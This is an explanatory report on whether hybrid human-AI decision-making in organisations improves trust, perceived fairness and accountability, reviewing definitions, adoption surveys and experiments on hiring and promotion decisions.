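# Whether hybrid human-AI decision-making improves trust and accountability in organisations

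## What do hybrid decision-making, trust and accountability mean?

In hybrid decision-making, an AI system and a person both contribute to a decision. Organisations use it to hire, schedule, appraise and promote staff, and the person usually makes the final decision. According to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, most software that takes on managerial tasks in European workplaces assists managers rather than fully automating their decisions. The usual hope is that involving a person makes the decision easier to trust and means that someone can answer for it afterwards. Whether it does depends on what the person does in practice, and on what "trust" and "accountability" mean.

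Suppose a firm has ten senior posts and 200 eligible employees. An AI system scores and ranks every employee on past appraisals, sales and attendance, and a manager uses the list to fill the posts. The manager is the reviewer, the person who sees the AI's recommendation and has authority to change it. Each of the 200 employees is a decision subject. If the manager promotes the employee ranked fourteenth instead of the one ranked ninth, she overrides the AI. If she promotes the top ten, she defers to it, whether or not the ranking is good.

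### Five ways to divide a decision

The same firm could split the work between manager and machine quite differently:

- The AI suggests and a human decides. The manager sees all 200 names with their scores and may pick anyone.
- The AI screens first and a human decides among those left. The system removes 150 names, and the manager picks ten of the remaining 50.
- A human reviews only flagged cases. The system settles every case that lies far from the cut-off and sends the manager 20 close calls.
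- The firm averages a human score and an AI score. The manager rates each employee without seeing the AI's rating, and a formula combines the two.
- The AI decides and a human hears appeals. The ten highest scorers get the posts automatically, and the manager opens a file only when someone complains.

A decision is fully automated if it takes effect without a person judging the case, so most decisions in a hybrid process can still be fully automated. By that definition, 150 of the screening firm's 190 rejections were fully automated, even though a manager chose everyone it promoted. Decisions about the 180 unflagged employees under selective review are also fully automated, as are those about everyone who does not appeal.

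With averaging, by contrast, the manager influences every case but cannot override any of them. If *A* is the AI's score, *M* the manager's and *w* the weight on the AI, the employee's total is *wA* + (1 − *w*)*M*. With equal weights, an employee whom the AI rates at 80 and the manager at 60 gets 70. To shift that total by ten points, the manager has to shift her own score by twenty, which may not be possible on a scale that stops at 100. Human involvement is meaningful only where the person has the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome (the law has its own tests), and the five arrangements differ greatly in how far they meet these conditions.

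### Trust is not the same as reliance

The standard definition of trust in management research predates the AI systems discussed here. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to the trusting party, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other.

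Trustworthiness is a separate concept, a belief about the other party, which Mayer and colleagues divided into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so the manager may be an excellent engineer but a poor judge of who will lead a team well. Benevolence is how much she wants good things for the employee, apart from any gain to herself. Integrity means that she keeps to principles the employee finds acceptable, so consistently promoting her friends would not count. A manager can have one of these qualities without the others, and a perceived lack of any one can be enough to undermine trust.

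Reliance is behaviour, and it depends on more than trust. In the 1995 model, a person compares their trust in the other party with the risk they see in the situation, and takes the risk only if their trust is greater. Two managers who trust the AI's ranking equally may therefore act differently because one is filling a junior post and the other is choosing a head of finance. People also go along with things they do not trust, either because a powerful superior expects it or because they have no alternative. A manager with 200 files and one free afternoon will probably approve the AI's list. An observer could learn from her approval rate how much she relied on the AI, but very little about whether she trusted it. People can also rely on AI too much, through automation bias (accepting automated advice without adequate checking), or too little, through algorithm aversion (preferring a human's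 judgement when an algorithm's is as good or better).

This definition is awkward to apply to AI. Mayer and colleagues restricted it to an identifiable party whom the trusting person sees as acting with volition. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. On a strict reading, then, the employee can trust or distrust the manager and the firm that bought the software, but not the ranking system itself. Many researchers ask people about "trust in AI" anyway. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and noted that researchers often use perception, attitude, acceptance and trust interchangeably, though they differ. A reported rise in trust may therefore be a rise in any of the four.

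According to the 1995 paper, a strong control system in an ordinary bureaucracy can stop trust from developing, because people read a manager's actions as responses to the control and not as signs of her character. The same reasoning applies to hybrid arrangements. If everyone knows that the firm expects managers to follow the ranking, people learn almost nothing about a manager from the promotion decisions she signs, so she gains little trust from a good decision and may lose little from a bad one.

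### Four kinds of fairness

Organisational justice is psychologists' term for perceived fairness at work. *Held to a Higher Standard?* (Fisher and Howardson, 2022), drawing on 2001 work by Colquitt and colleagues, describes four kinds on which the field has largely converged. Distributive justice concerns the outcome, such as whether the right ten people got the posts. Procedural justice concerns how the firm reached that outcome. Informational justice concerns the explanation the employee receives, and interpersonal justice concerns whether the people involved treated her with respect. Some researchers combine the last two as "interactional justice".

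Fisher and Howardson take a well-known list of criteria for procedural justice from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal. A fair procedure applies its rules consistently, keeps out bias, uses accurate information, has some means of correcting errors, takes account of the views of the groups it affects, and meets the ethical standards of the person judging it. None of these criteria requires the decision-maker to be a human or a machine. A ranking system looks strong on consistency, and a manager who can override it provides a means of correction. But every override, even a well-founded one, means the firm did not apply the same formula to everybody, so allowing overrides may improve correction while reducing consistency. Whether employees care more about correction or consistency is an empirical question.

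### Accountability needs someone to answer to

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This sense comes from public administration and is narrower than everyday usage, where calling a manager accountable is often just a way to praise her.

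Each part of the definition can fail separately. Suppose the employee ranked fourteenth does not get a post and takes her case to an appeals panel. The manager is the actor and the panel is the forum. If the manager can report that she followed the ranking but cannot explain the ranking itself, the panel gets information without a justification. If the panel cannot reverse the decision or discipline anyone, it can hear an explanation but not impose consequences. If the firm has only an email address for complaints, there may be no forum at all. The actor need not be the manager, however. Bovens (2005) allowed it to be an individual or an agency, so a firm can be answerable for its promotion system even if no single manager could explain it.

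Blame is related to accountability, but it is a judgement that people make about someone. According to the theory that Fisher and Howardson summarised, people blame someone for an unfair event when they think the person acted at their own discretion and could have done otherwise. Accountability in Bovens's sense is an arrangement that an organisation either has or lacks, so people can blame a manager even in a firm where nobody has to answer for anything.

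### Whose reaction, and how researchers measure it

The reviewer, the decision subject and the observer may react differently to a hybrid decision, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the others. The reviewer has her own professional standing to consider. Fisher and Howardson reported that hiring managers tend to prefer their expert judgement to standardised methods, partly because they feel such methods reduce their value as experts, though that research concerned simple formulas and computer programs, not modern AI. The decision subject has a career at stake. The observer has no stake in the particular decision. Most members of the public who answer surveys about AI are observers, as are colleagues who only hear how the firm promotes people.

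Much of the evidence on observers comes from plain surveys. In the review by Biały and colleagues, nearly 60% of the studies relied on them, and 12.4% used survey experiments. Plain surveys record what people think, but researchers have to vary something to learn what causes those views.

*AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (Bankins, Formosa and colleagues, 2022) reports a vignette experiment, in which researchers vary the details of a short story and compare readers' responses. The study gave 446 adults in North America up to three stories each about working at an invented professional services firm. The 24 stories differed in whether a manager or an "AI algorithm" made the decision, whether it went well or badly for the employee, and which of six matters, such as promotion, it concerned. Participants then rated how respectfully the firm had treated them, how far they trusted the decision-maker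 and whether it was suited to the role. They generally rated their treatment as more respectful when a manager made the decision and when the decision went well for them. Because the researchers assigned the stories at random, they could attribute differences in the answers to differences in the stories. However, the experiment measured only how people say they would feel about imagined decisions. It also compared AI with managers but included no story in which an AI ranks candidates and a manager decides, so it provides only indirect evidence about hybrid decisions.

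A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. For example, respondents might choose between two promotion systems that vary at random in who decides, whether employees receive reasons, whether they can appeal and how often the system errs. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can estimate the average effect of each on respondents' choices. The researcher can also learn whether people want a human involved for its own sake or would accept a lower error rate instead, although the choices are still hypothetical.

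In a field experiment, the decisions have real consequences. A firm might randomly choose some departments where managers use an AI ranking of candidates, leave managers in the others to decide alone, and then record overrides, complaints and resignations. This gives the best evidence of what people do, but each experiment covers only one organisation and measures trust only if researchers also ask about it. It also can't show how an employee who was passed over would have performed in the post.

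### How common these decisions are

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed over 6,000 firms in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Algorithmic management here means any software that fully or partly automates tasks managers traditionally did. An OECD brief on the same survey, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, reports that 90% of firms in the United States had at least one such tool, compared with 79% on average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

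Those totals are much too high as estimates of AI-assisted decisions about people, because the tools need not involve AI and the definition includes software that only collects data about workers. Tools that evaluate workers are closer to the promotion example. For these, the share falls to 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan, but stays at about 90% in the United States. Even these tools set targets, reward or sanction performance and keep leaderboards, which is not quite the same as choosing whom to promote.

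The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later surveyed 70,316 workers across all EU member states in 2024–2025. The researchers described the survey in Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) concluded from the data that algorithmic management, including automated performance evaluation, is less common than digital monitoring but still significant. EPRS cautioned that surveys across the EU measure adoption inconsistently, so the employers' and workers' figures are hard to compare directly.

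The most useful recent American figures on AI in the strict sense come from a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human resources staff by SHRM, their professional body. Of these, 39% had AI in their HR function and 27% had it in recruiting, mostly for routine work such as parsing résumés and scheduling interviews. Talent management, which probably includes promotion, was among the areas that used AI least. 60% of the largest organisations had AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones.

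Vendors' surveys produce far higher figures. O'Bannon's (2026) *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* takes its figure from a poll of 1,000 American hiring managers by MyPerfectResume, a company that sells help with résumés. That poll and SHRM's survey asked different people different questions, and a manager who had once pasted an application into a chatbot could honestly answer yes to MyPerfectResume's. NewsNation's *Managers are using AI to determine raises, promotions, layoffs* raised the same difficulty about another vendor's poll, which did not specify whether managers used AI to organise performance data or to help decide whom to fire. SHRM's lower figures are the safer guide, and they suggest that AI is much more common in hiring than in promotion.

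### Why the question divides

In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said that the tools improved their decisions. Among managers who use the tools, the most common concern, reported by 28%, was that nobody could tell who was accountable when a decision was wrong. A firm can make better decisions with the tools and still have unclear accountability. The 60% figure also reflects managers' own impressions, and whether decisions improve depends on whether they are compared with those of the manager alone or the AI alone. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, cited a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which combinations of humans and AI did better on average than humans alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

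Perceived fairness need not follow either of these. Participants in the experiment by Bankins and colleagues preferred, on some measures, a favourable AI decision to an unfavourable human one. This suggests that people's reports of fair treatment partly reflect whether they got what they wanted.

Finally, the promotion manager might approve the AI's top ten every year without opening a file. Employees who hear that a manager made the decision may well think it fairer than one made by software. But the decisions are no better or worse than the software's, because the ten names are the same. If the employee ranked fourteenth appeals, the panel will question a manager who has the authority to explain the decision but doesn't know the reasons for it.

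## Is a decision shared with a human judged fairer than an AI's alone?

People usually judge a shared decision fairer than an AI's alone, provided they learn that a person will examine the case and reach her own view. The advantage is much less certain if the person only oversees the AI, and in one 2026 experiment people rated a shared decision as less fair than either a human's or an AI's. Much of the research compares only human decisions with algorithmic ones. These comparisons are still useful because they show whether people judge algorithmic decisions less fair, which is the disadvantage that human involvement would need to remove.

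### The penalty for using an algorithm

*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 53 studies, with 73 separate samples and 24,578 participants. Algorithmic decision-making was associated with lower ratings of justice, fairness and trust. People also tended to find employers that used algorithms less attractive and were less inclined to pursue a job with them.

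Researchers often express such a result as a correlation. If they code a human decision as 0 and an algorithmic one as 1, a negative correlation means that people reacted worse to the algorithm. It is hard to tell from a correlation whether the effect is large or small, but a standard formula converts it into the distance between the two group averages:

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation and *d* is the distance in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. The formula assumes two groups of about equal size. As an illustration, a hypothetical correlation of −.20 gives a *d* of −0.40 divided by 0.98, or about −0.41.

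A gap of 0.41 standard deviations is about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the ratings follow a bell curve, and people who rated a human's decision are paired at random with people who rated an algorithm's, the human's decision will get the higher rating in about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The algorithm's decision will still get the higher rating in about 39% of pairs.

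The meta-analysis also bears on shared decisions, though only indirectly. In some of its studies the algorithm made the decision (automation), and in others it supported a person who did (augmentation). Moritz and colleagues found that people's reactions depended on this difference, which they call the extent of the decision. The only other condition they single out as making a difference is the type of interaction, though they also examined who was reacting and what the task was.

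The studies compare each arrangement with a human deciding alone, and participants weren't randomly assigned between the two groups of studies, so the meta-analysis can't separate the effect of adding a human from other differences between the groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the algorithm scored 0.4 standard deviations below a human in the automation studies but only 0.2 below in the augmentation studies. The human's involvement might explain the difference, but so might the type of decision, if most automation studies concerned job interviews, most augmentation studies concerned shift rotas, and people mind algorithms less for rotas. To isolate the human's effect, researchers would need to assign people at random to a shared decision or a fully automated one within the same experiment.

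### When the human analyses every case

*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,598 people in the United States, recruited through the online marketplace MTurk. Participants read about three government decisions: where police should search people for weapons, whom a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Each participant saw only one of four procedures, applied to all three decisions, and rated its fairness from 1 to 7. Participants did not learn how any case turned out, so a welcome outcome could not raise their ratings.

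In the human-only version of the police case, a senior officer studied past assaults, assessed the risk in each area and decided whether to order searches. In the fully automated version, an algorithm did all of this and the officer could not override it. The other two versions were hybrids that left the final decision to the officer. In the high-involvement hybrid, the officer always did a separate analysis after seeing the algorithm's. In the low-involvement hybrid, the officer analysed only some cases and usually relied on the algorithm alone. Participants also rated how accurate they expected each procedure to be.

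| Procedure | Fairness (1–7) | Expected accuracy (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, human analyses every case | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Hybrid, human analyses some cases | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone, no override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Both hybrid procedures were judged fairer than the algorithm alone. The low-involvement version scored 0.20 points higher, even though the officer mostly followed the algorithm. Requiring the officer to analyse every case added another 0.36. The officer had the same authority in both versions, so most of the improvement came from the analysis. If employees know that their firm's promotion manager can override the ranking but has no time to read the files, the firm should expect only the smaller gain.

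None of these differences is large. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed a standard deviation of 1.55 when calculating the smallest difference their experiment could detect. On that assumption, the full 0.56-point gap between the algorithm and the more active officer is 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about .18. Participants also rated all four procedures above the midpoint of the scale on average, so they considered even the algorithm alone more fair than unfair.

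The high-involvement hybrid scored 0.31 points higher than the unaided officer. The low-involvement hybrid scored 0.05 points lower than the officer, a difference that could easily be chance. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach concluded that people perceived the low-involvement hybrid and the officer as equally fair. That is slightly too strong, since by their own calculation the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.3 points or more. Still, any penalty was small, even though participants had read in plain words that the officer would usually rely on the algorithm. This counts against expecting public disapproval to keep reviewers diligent.

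Expected accuracy helps to explain the pattern. When the researchers held accuracy ratings constant, the active hybrid's lead over the unaided officer shrank to borderline significance, while the penalty for the algorithm alone hardly changed. This suggests that people preferred the hybrid to the human mainly because they thought it would get more cases right, and disliked full automation for some other reason. The first half of that conclusion is less certain, because participants rated accuracy straight after fairness and might have called a procedure accurate because they already considered it fair. To settle this, researchers would have to tell people how accurate each procedure is and vary the figure at random.

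The high-involvement procedure may also have scored higher than the human procedure because it had two analyses of every case instead of one. If people simply like a second opinion, two officers working separately might have scored as well as an officer and an algorithm, but the experiment did not test this. Its sample was also not representative of the public, as 63% were men and over three-quarters had at least a four-year degree. The experiment took place before chatbots were widely used, so people's expectations of a "computer algorithm" may have changed since.

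### When the human only supervises

Two other experiments found no significant difference in perceived fairness between hybrid decision-making and full automation. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In the first, by Wang and colleagues, a person supervised every decision the algorithm made. In the second, which Yurrita and others published in 2023, a person stepped in only when the AI had low confidence in its output. Each may have missed a small difference, so neither is strong evidence that adding a human has no effect.

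The 2023 result makes sense from the point of view of one person being judged. An employee who hears that the promotion manager sees only 20 close calls out of 200 cases has a one-in-ten chance of being judged by a human, and so has little reason to rate the process as fairer. This doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' result, because their supervisor covered every case. That result may instead reflect the difference between supervising a decision and making it.

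Yurrita and colleagues gave the human a larger role in their 2025 experiment. They recruited 223 people online in Global North countries and told them about a municipality looking for illegal holiday rentals. In the hybrid version, an AI screened properties that neighbours or others had reported. A civil servant then evaluated its output and used her own judgement to decide whether to send the owner a warning. In the automated version, the AI's output alone triggered the warning. The researchers also varied whether the AI applied rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used public records or camera footage. No version had a civil servant working alone, so the experiment can compare the hybrid only with automation.

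Participants rated the hybrid process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale, more than twice the gain from the active officer in the 2022 experiment. They also rated the hybrid decision-maker higher on all three components of trustworthiness: ability, benevolence and integrity. The type of model and the source of the data had no clear effect on perceived integrity on their own, although holiday-rental hosts had discussed both at length when the researchers interviewed them beforehand.

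On a scale from −3 to 3, the automated decision-maker averaged −1.68 for benevolence and the hybrid −0.49. The difference of about 0.9 standard deviations is large by the standards of this research, but both averages are negative, so involving a civil servant only made the decision-maker seem less uncaring. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that the negative scores have to do with the decision-maker being a public authority, since a homeowner can't switch to another municipality, and that some people may have found the warning letter harsh.

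They explain the conflict with the earlier experiments by distinguishing advisory from supervisory control. Under advisory control, the AI provides information and the human decides, whereas under supervisory control, the AI decides and the human monitors it and steps in if something looks wrong. Their own hybrid was advisory, while those tested by Wang and colleagues and in the 2023 experiment were supervisory. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results fit this explanation well, since the officer had the final say in both of their hybrids and both scored above full automation.

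This account is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it directly. A direct test would take one decision, such as the holiday rentals, and randomly tell some people that the civil servant decides and others that she monitors. Without such a test, the studies differ in too many other ways to show whether the account is right. One difference is the order of the questions. In the 2025 experiment, people rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity, and explained each set of ratings in writing, before they rated the fairness of the process. Someone who has just written about whether an AI can mean well may give it a lower fairness score than someone who hasn't. Yurrita and colleagues name the difference in method as a second possible reason for their result. They had also shown participants a diagram of the workflow and a worked example, so participants were unlikely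 to overlook the civil servant, whereas employees who hear about a new promotion system in a single email may well not notice that a manager is involved.

### A shared decision that came last

Merz, Shollo and Hopf (2026), in *Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making*, found the opposite. In an online experiment with 224 people about ethically sensitive decisions, they compared a human alone, an AI alone and a combination of the two, each with and without an explanation. The combination scored lowest on procedural justice. Explanations raised the scores of all three somewhat, but did not make up for the combination's lower ratings.

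The researchers call the phenomenon "Hybrid Dysphoria", a discomfort that comes from the ambiguity of human-AI collaboration. For example, an employee turned down by either a manager or software alone knows which one judged her. If the manager used software to help decide, she can't tell whether the manager formed a view or passed on the software's.

Ambiguity could also explain some of the disagreement with the other experiments, which specified who did what. In the 2022 study, some participants read that the officer would "always" conduct a separate analysis, while others read that the officer would only "sometimes" do so and gave lower ratings. But even this vaguer arrangement scored above the algorithm alone, so ambiguity would have to have lowered ratings much more in the 2026 experiment for the hybrid to come last.

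According to Merz and colleagues, perceived benevolence largely explains the differences between the three arrangements. This suggests a further reason, though only a conjectural one. A manager who could have considered the case herself but relied on software may look as if she did not care enough to do the work, whereas software that decides alone never had that choice. Her discretion also makes her easier to blame than an AI.

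The two recent experiments contradict each other on benevolence, however. In the holiday-rental study, participants saw the hybrid as more benevolent than the AI alone, but benevolence had no significant relation to fairness once the researchers controlled for ability and integrity. A one-point rise in perceived integrity was associated with a 0.63-point rise in fairness, and a one-point rise in perceived ability with a 0.42-point rise. The experiments may disagree partly because Yurrita and colleagues asked for a single overall fairness rating, while Merz and colleagues measured procedural justice. The type of decision probably matters too. People may care most about accuracy when a city checks whether someone has broken a letting rule, but about goodwill when a case is ethically sensitive.

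The 2026 experiment had 224 participants. The 2022 study had seven times as many, and found an advantage over full automation for both of its hybrids. It is therefore still more likely than not that adding a human who really judges the case improves perceived fairness. But the 2026 result means that an organisation can no longer assume a hybrid arrangement will at worst be neutral, and it is a reason to tell people exactly what the human did.

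The experiment also usefully varied explanations separately from the decision-maker. Suppose a researcher tells one group of applicants that an AI decides, and tells another that a recruiter checks every AI decision, that applicants will receive reasons, and that they can ask for a correction. If the second group gives higher ratings, she can't tell how much of the difference is due to the recruiter. Explanations helped all three arrangements in the 2026 experiment, and Yurrita and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations improved informational fairness and a chance to appeal contributed to fairness perceptions. Studies that bundle human oversight with transparency will therefore tend to overstate what the human adds.

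### The task, and what people compare it with

The study closest to ordinary management, *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions* (Nagtegaal, 2021), is also one of the oldest and smallest. Nagtegaal ran two survey experiments with 109 Dutch public employees, expecting their views to depend on how complex the decision was. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's summary, employees thought a human was fairer than an algorithm for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and an algorithm was fairer for simpler ones. They rated a combination of the two in between, and its rating was not statistically distinguishable from that of the human alone. With so few participants, the study could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction.

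If the pattern holds, the value of adding a human varies between decisions within the same firm. Calculating leave entitlements is simple and easy to quantify, so involving a manager may not make the decision seem fairer and could even make it seem less fair. Choosing which of 200 employees will lead a team well is much harder to quantify, and people are more likely to want a human involved.

In Yurrita and colleagues' account of the same study, employees preferred the hybrid to a human alone for complex tasks only when the same people saw both options side by side (a within-subject design). The preference did not hold when each person saw one option and the researcher compared the groups (a between-subjects design). The two designs answer slightly different questions. Seeing both procedures together draws attention to the one difference between them and invites people to reason about which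 should be better. Someone who sees only one procedure has to judge it against whatever she already has in mind.

Both situations occur in organisations. An employee who joins after the firm has introduced its ranking system knows only one procedure, much like a participant who sees a single option. Colleagues who were there before will compare it with the old one, and their judgement will depend on whether the hybrid added a machine to decisions managers used to make alone or a person to decisions software used to make alone. The same arrangement could therefore be well received in one department and badly received in another. The experiments of 2022 and 2025 both compared separate groups, so their results apply more to the newcomer than to her colleagues.

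People's opinion of the human involved also matters. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found a similar ordering of their procedures in all three settings, but participants gave lower ratings overall in the policing scenario and judged purely human decisions more harshly there. They also cite several studies in which people preferred automated decisions. In a 2020 survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues, students rated admissions decisions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than those by a human committee. In a 2021 experiment by Miller and Keiser, Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force employed too few Black officers.

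None of those studies included a hybrid, but they suggest that employees who believe their manager promotes her friends have little reason to welcome her power to override the software's ranking, and some may think the software fairer without her.

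## What do people value in the human's part?

Job applicants mostly value having a person make the decision, and they also want a remedy they can use themselves, such as an appeal. They want an appeal about as much when a hiring system makes few mistakes as when it makes many, which suggests they want it for more than correcting errors. But people who expect the human to be prejudiced against them want a human decision-maker much less, and many of them prefer the AI.

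### Two reasons for wanting a human

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tests two accounts from research on procedural justice. The error-correction account, which goes back to work by Thibaut and Walker in the 1970s, holds that people value a procedure for the control it gives them over the outcome. On this account, an employee wants a manager to read her file because the manager might notice that the software counted six months of parental leave as poor attendance.

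Lind and Tyler's standing account holds that a hearing shows the employee that the firm respects her and takes her seriously, which she may value even if the hearing changes nothing. Older research supports this. Folger found in 1977 that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their outcome, and later research found that people judged a decision fairer after giving their views, even when it was too late to affect the decision.

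The accounts make different predictions about what happens as a system makes more mistakes. Suppose that the value of an appeal to an applicant is

*V* = *s* + *b* × *c* × *e*

where *e* is the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects, *c* is the share of those rejections that an appeal would reverse, *b* is what a reversal is worth to her, and *s* is what being heard is worth to her in itself. If appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections, they rescue five in every 100 qualified applicants when the error rate is 10%, and 15 when it is 30%. If people care only about correcting errors, *s* is zero and the value of an appeal should triple. If they care only about standing, its value should stay the same. Anyone who cares about both should fall somewhere in between.

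### What job seekers chose

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt ran a conjoint experiment with 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each respondent saw eight pairs of hiring systems, chose the one in each pair they would rather be evaluated by, and rated how acceptable each was. The systems varied at random in six ways: who decided, what share of qualified applicants were wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), whether applicants received an explanation, whether they could opt out and have a human evaluate them from the start, whether they could appeal a rejection to a human, and whether the system was independently audited for bias. The researchers registered their hypotheses and planned analysis before examining the data.

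Each choice was between two systems, so a feature that nobody cared about would leave a system with a 50% chance of being chosen. Respondents chose a system 32% of the time when its AI decided alone, and 60% of the time when its AI made suggestions and a human decided. The effects below are regression estimates, averaged over all combinations of the other features.

| Feature | Change in probability of being chosen |
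|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides (instead of AI alone) | +0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| AI screens first, human decides (instead of AI alone) | +0.257 |
| Appeal to a human after rejection | +0.156 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | +0.129 |
| Explanation of the decision | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

When the two arrangements with a human are combined, involving a human raised the probability by 0.272. This effect is statistically indistinguishable from that of wrongly rejecting 20 fewer of every 100 qualified applicants. Wang and colleagues point out that these effects are not rates of exchange, so applicants would not necessarily accept the extra errors in exchange for a human. The comparison also depends on the range of error rates the researchers chose. Cutting wrongful rejections from 3% to 1% would probably have mattered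 much less.

Still, respondents strongly preferred to have a human involved even when the error rate was the same, which is hard to explain if people want a human only to correct errors. The rate described the whole hiring system, so taken literally, it already accounted for any mistakes the human caught or made. Some respondents may have read it as the AI's own error rate, though, and expected the human to improve on it.

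### Does an appeal matter more when errors are common?

The appeal is the clearest test because a rejected applicant can use it directly to get a mistake reversed. At a 10% error rate, offering an appeal raised the probability of choosing a system by 0.150. This effect grew by only 0.001 across the whole range of error rates, whereas an effect proportional to the error rate would have reached 0.45 at 30%.

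A study may find no statistically significant change only because it was too small to detect one. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test to see whether they could rule out a change large enough to matter. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of less than 0.05 in either direction would be negligible. They then checked whether the 90% confidence interval for each change lay entirely within that range. The interval for the appeal was −0.020 to +0.022, well within the range, and the intervals for the opt-out, the explanation and the audit were also within it.

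The bound of 0.05 is a matter of judgement, and it is more convincing for the appeal than for the audit. The audit's effect was only 0.066 at a 10% error rate. Its interval includes increases of up to 0.032, about half of that effect, which one could reasonably call a real change.

Human involvement was the exception. Its effect was 0.285 when systems wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and 0.289 at 20%, but fell to 0.239 at 30%. The estimated change from 10% to 30% was −0.046, with an interval from −0.067 to −0.025, which extends beyond the bound. This result doesn't support the error-correction account, which predicts an increase. It also doesn't show that people want a human less as errors rise, because the decline was not significant in a logit model, which measures effects on the odds of a choice instead of its probability.

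Another comparison counts against the error-correction account. When an AI screens people first, the human who then decides never sees those it removed. Someone worried about mistakes should therefore prefer an AI that only makes suggestions, and more strongly as mistakes become more common. Respondents preferred the AI that only makes suggestions by 0.030, but this preference was practically the same at every error rate.

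The opt-out result is a reason to be cautious about all this. The right to ask for a human evaluation had almost the same effect whether or not a human was involved, although one would expect it to be worth less if a human already makes the decision. Perhaps respondents counted the attractive features in each column without working out how one affected another. If so, the value of the appeal would have stayed constant whatever their reason for wanting it. Wang and colleagues offer two other explanations. Applicants may doubt that an appeal will work in a system that makes many mistakes, which in the formula means that *c* falls as *e* rises. They may also take the option to appeal as a sign that the system performs better than its stated error rate.

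The experiment is good evidence against the simplest version of the error-correction account, but does not establish the standing account. The researchers did not measure whether respondents felt respected, and they note that a concern for dignity or a distrust of unaccountable systems would produce the same pattern. Earlier findings are also mixed. The researchers cite a 2022 study by Nussberger and colleagues in which people valued being able to interpret an AI's decisions however accurate it was, but rated this as less important when it was more accurate. This is roughly what we would expect if people cared about both correction and something else.

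These findings also have the usual limits of stated choices. Respondents could not reject both systems, and the appeals and opt-outs they were offered took no time or effort. They came from the online panel Prolific, and three-quarters said an AI had evaluated them before. Real applicants may also apply to firms whose methods they dislike. Respondents' intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for their belief that such employers have the right to decide this way. A steady flow of applications therefore doesn't show that applicants accept a firm's procedure.

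### Being reduced to a number

People may also want a human involved because they think software cannot recognise what is relevant. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn’t fair*, call this worry "algorithmic reductionism". People think that an algorithm turns qualities such as leadership into numbers or ignores them (quantification), and therefore fails to consider a person's record in context (decontextualization).

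This belief doesn't fully fit either account. It concerns accuracy, as the error-correction account does, but the remedy is to consider the right information from the start rather than correct the decision later. Being treated as a number can also be insulting, and Newman and colleagues acknowledge that people may experience an incomplete evaluation as disrespectful.

In their first experiment, 199 people recruited online read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, with either managers or an algorithm choosing the workers. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the managers' process 4.92 for fairness and the algorithm's 4.21. They thought both gave about equal weight to quantitative factors such as hours worked, but the algorithm gave less weight to qualitative ones such as leadership and attitude (4.53, compared with 5.43 for managers). They also believed the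 algorithm considered more factors in total, so they weren't objecting to the amount of information it used.

Participants also rated the algorithm's process as much less typical than the managers' (38 out of 100, compared with 67), and they tended to rate typical processes as fairer. When the researchers controlled for typicality, the difference in perceived attention to qualitative factors still helped to explain the fairness gap. Even so, some of the resistance may fade as people get used to AI in personnel decisions.

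A larger experiment with 1,654 employees of a private university tested separately how who makes a decision and what they consider affect people's views of it. The employees read about a possible new process for promotions, layoffs and pay, run by either a human resources team or an algorithm. The process emphasised either quantitative factors, such as project completion rates, or qualitative ones, such as potential for growth. Using the team instead of the algorithm raised perceived fairness by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, while emphasising qualitative instead of quantitative factors raised it by 0.28. Both changes also increased employees' stated commitment to the university. A firm whose managers use only sales and attendance figures would therefore lose much of what people hope to gain from having a human decide.

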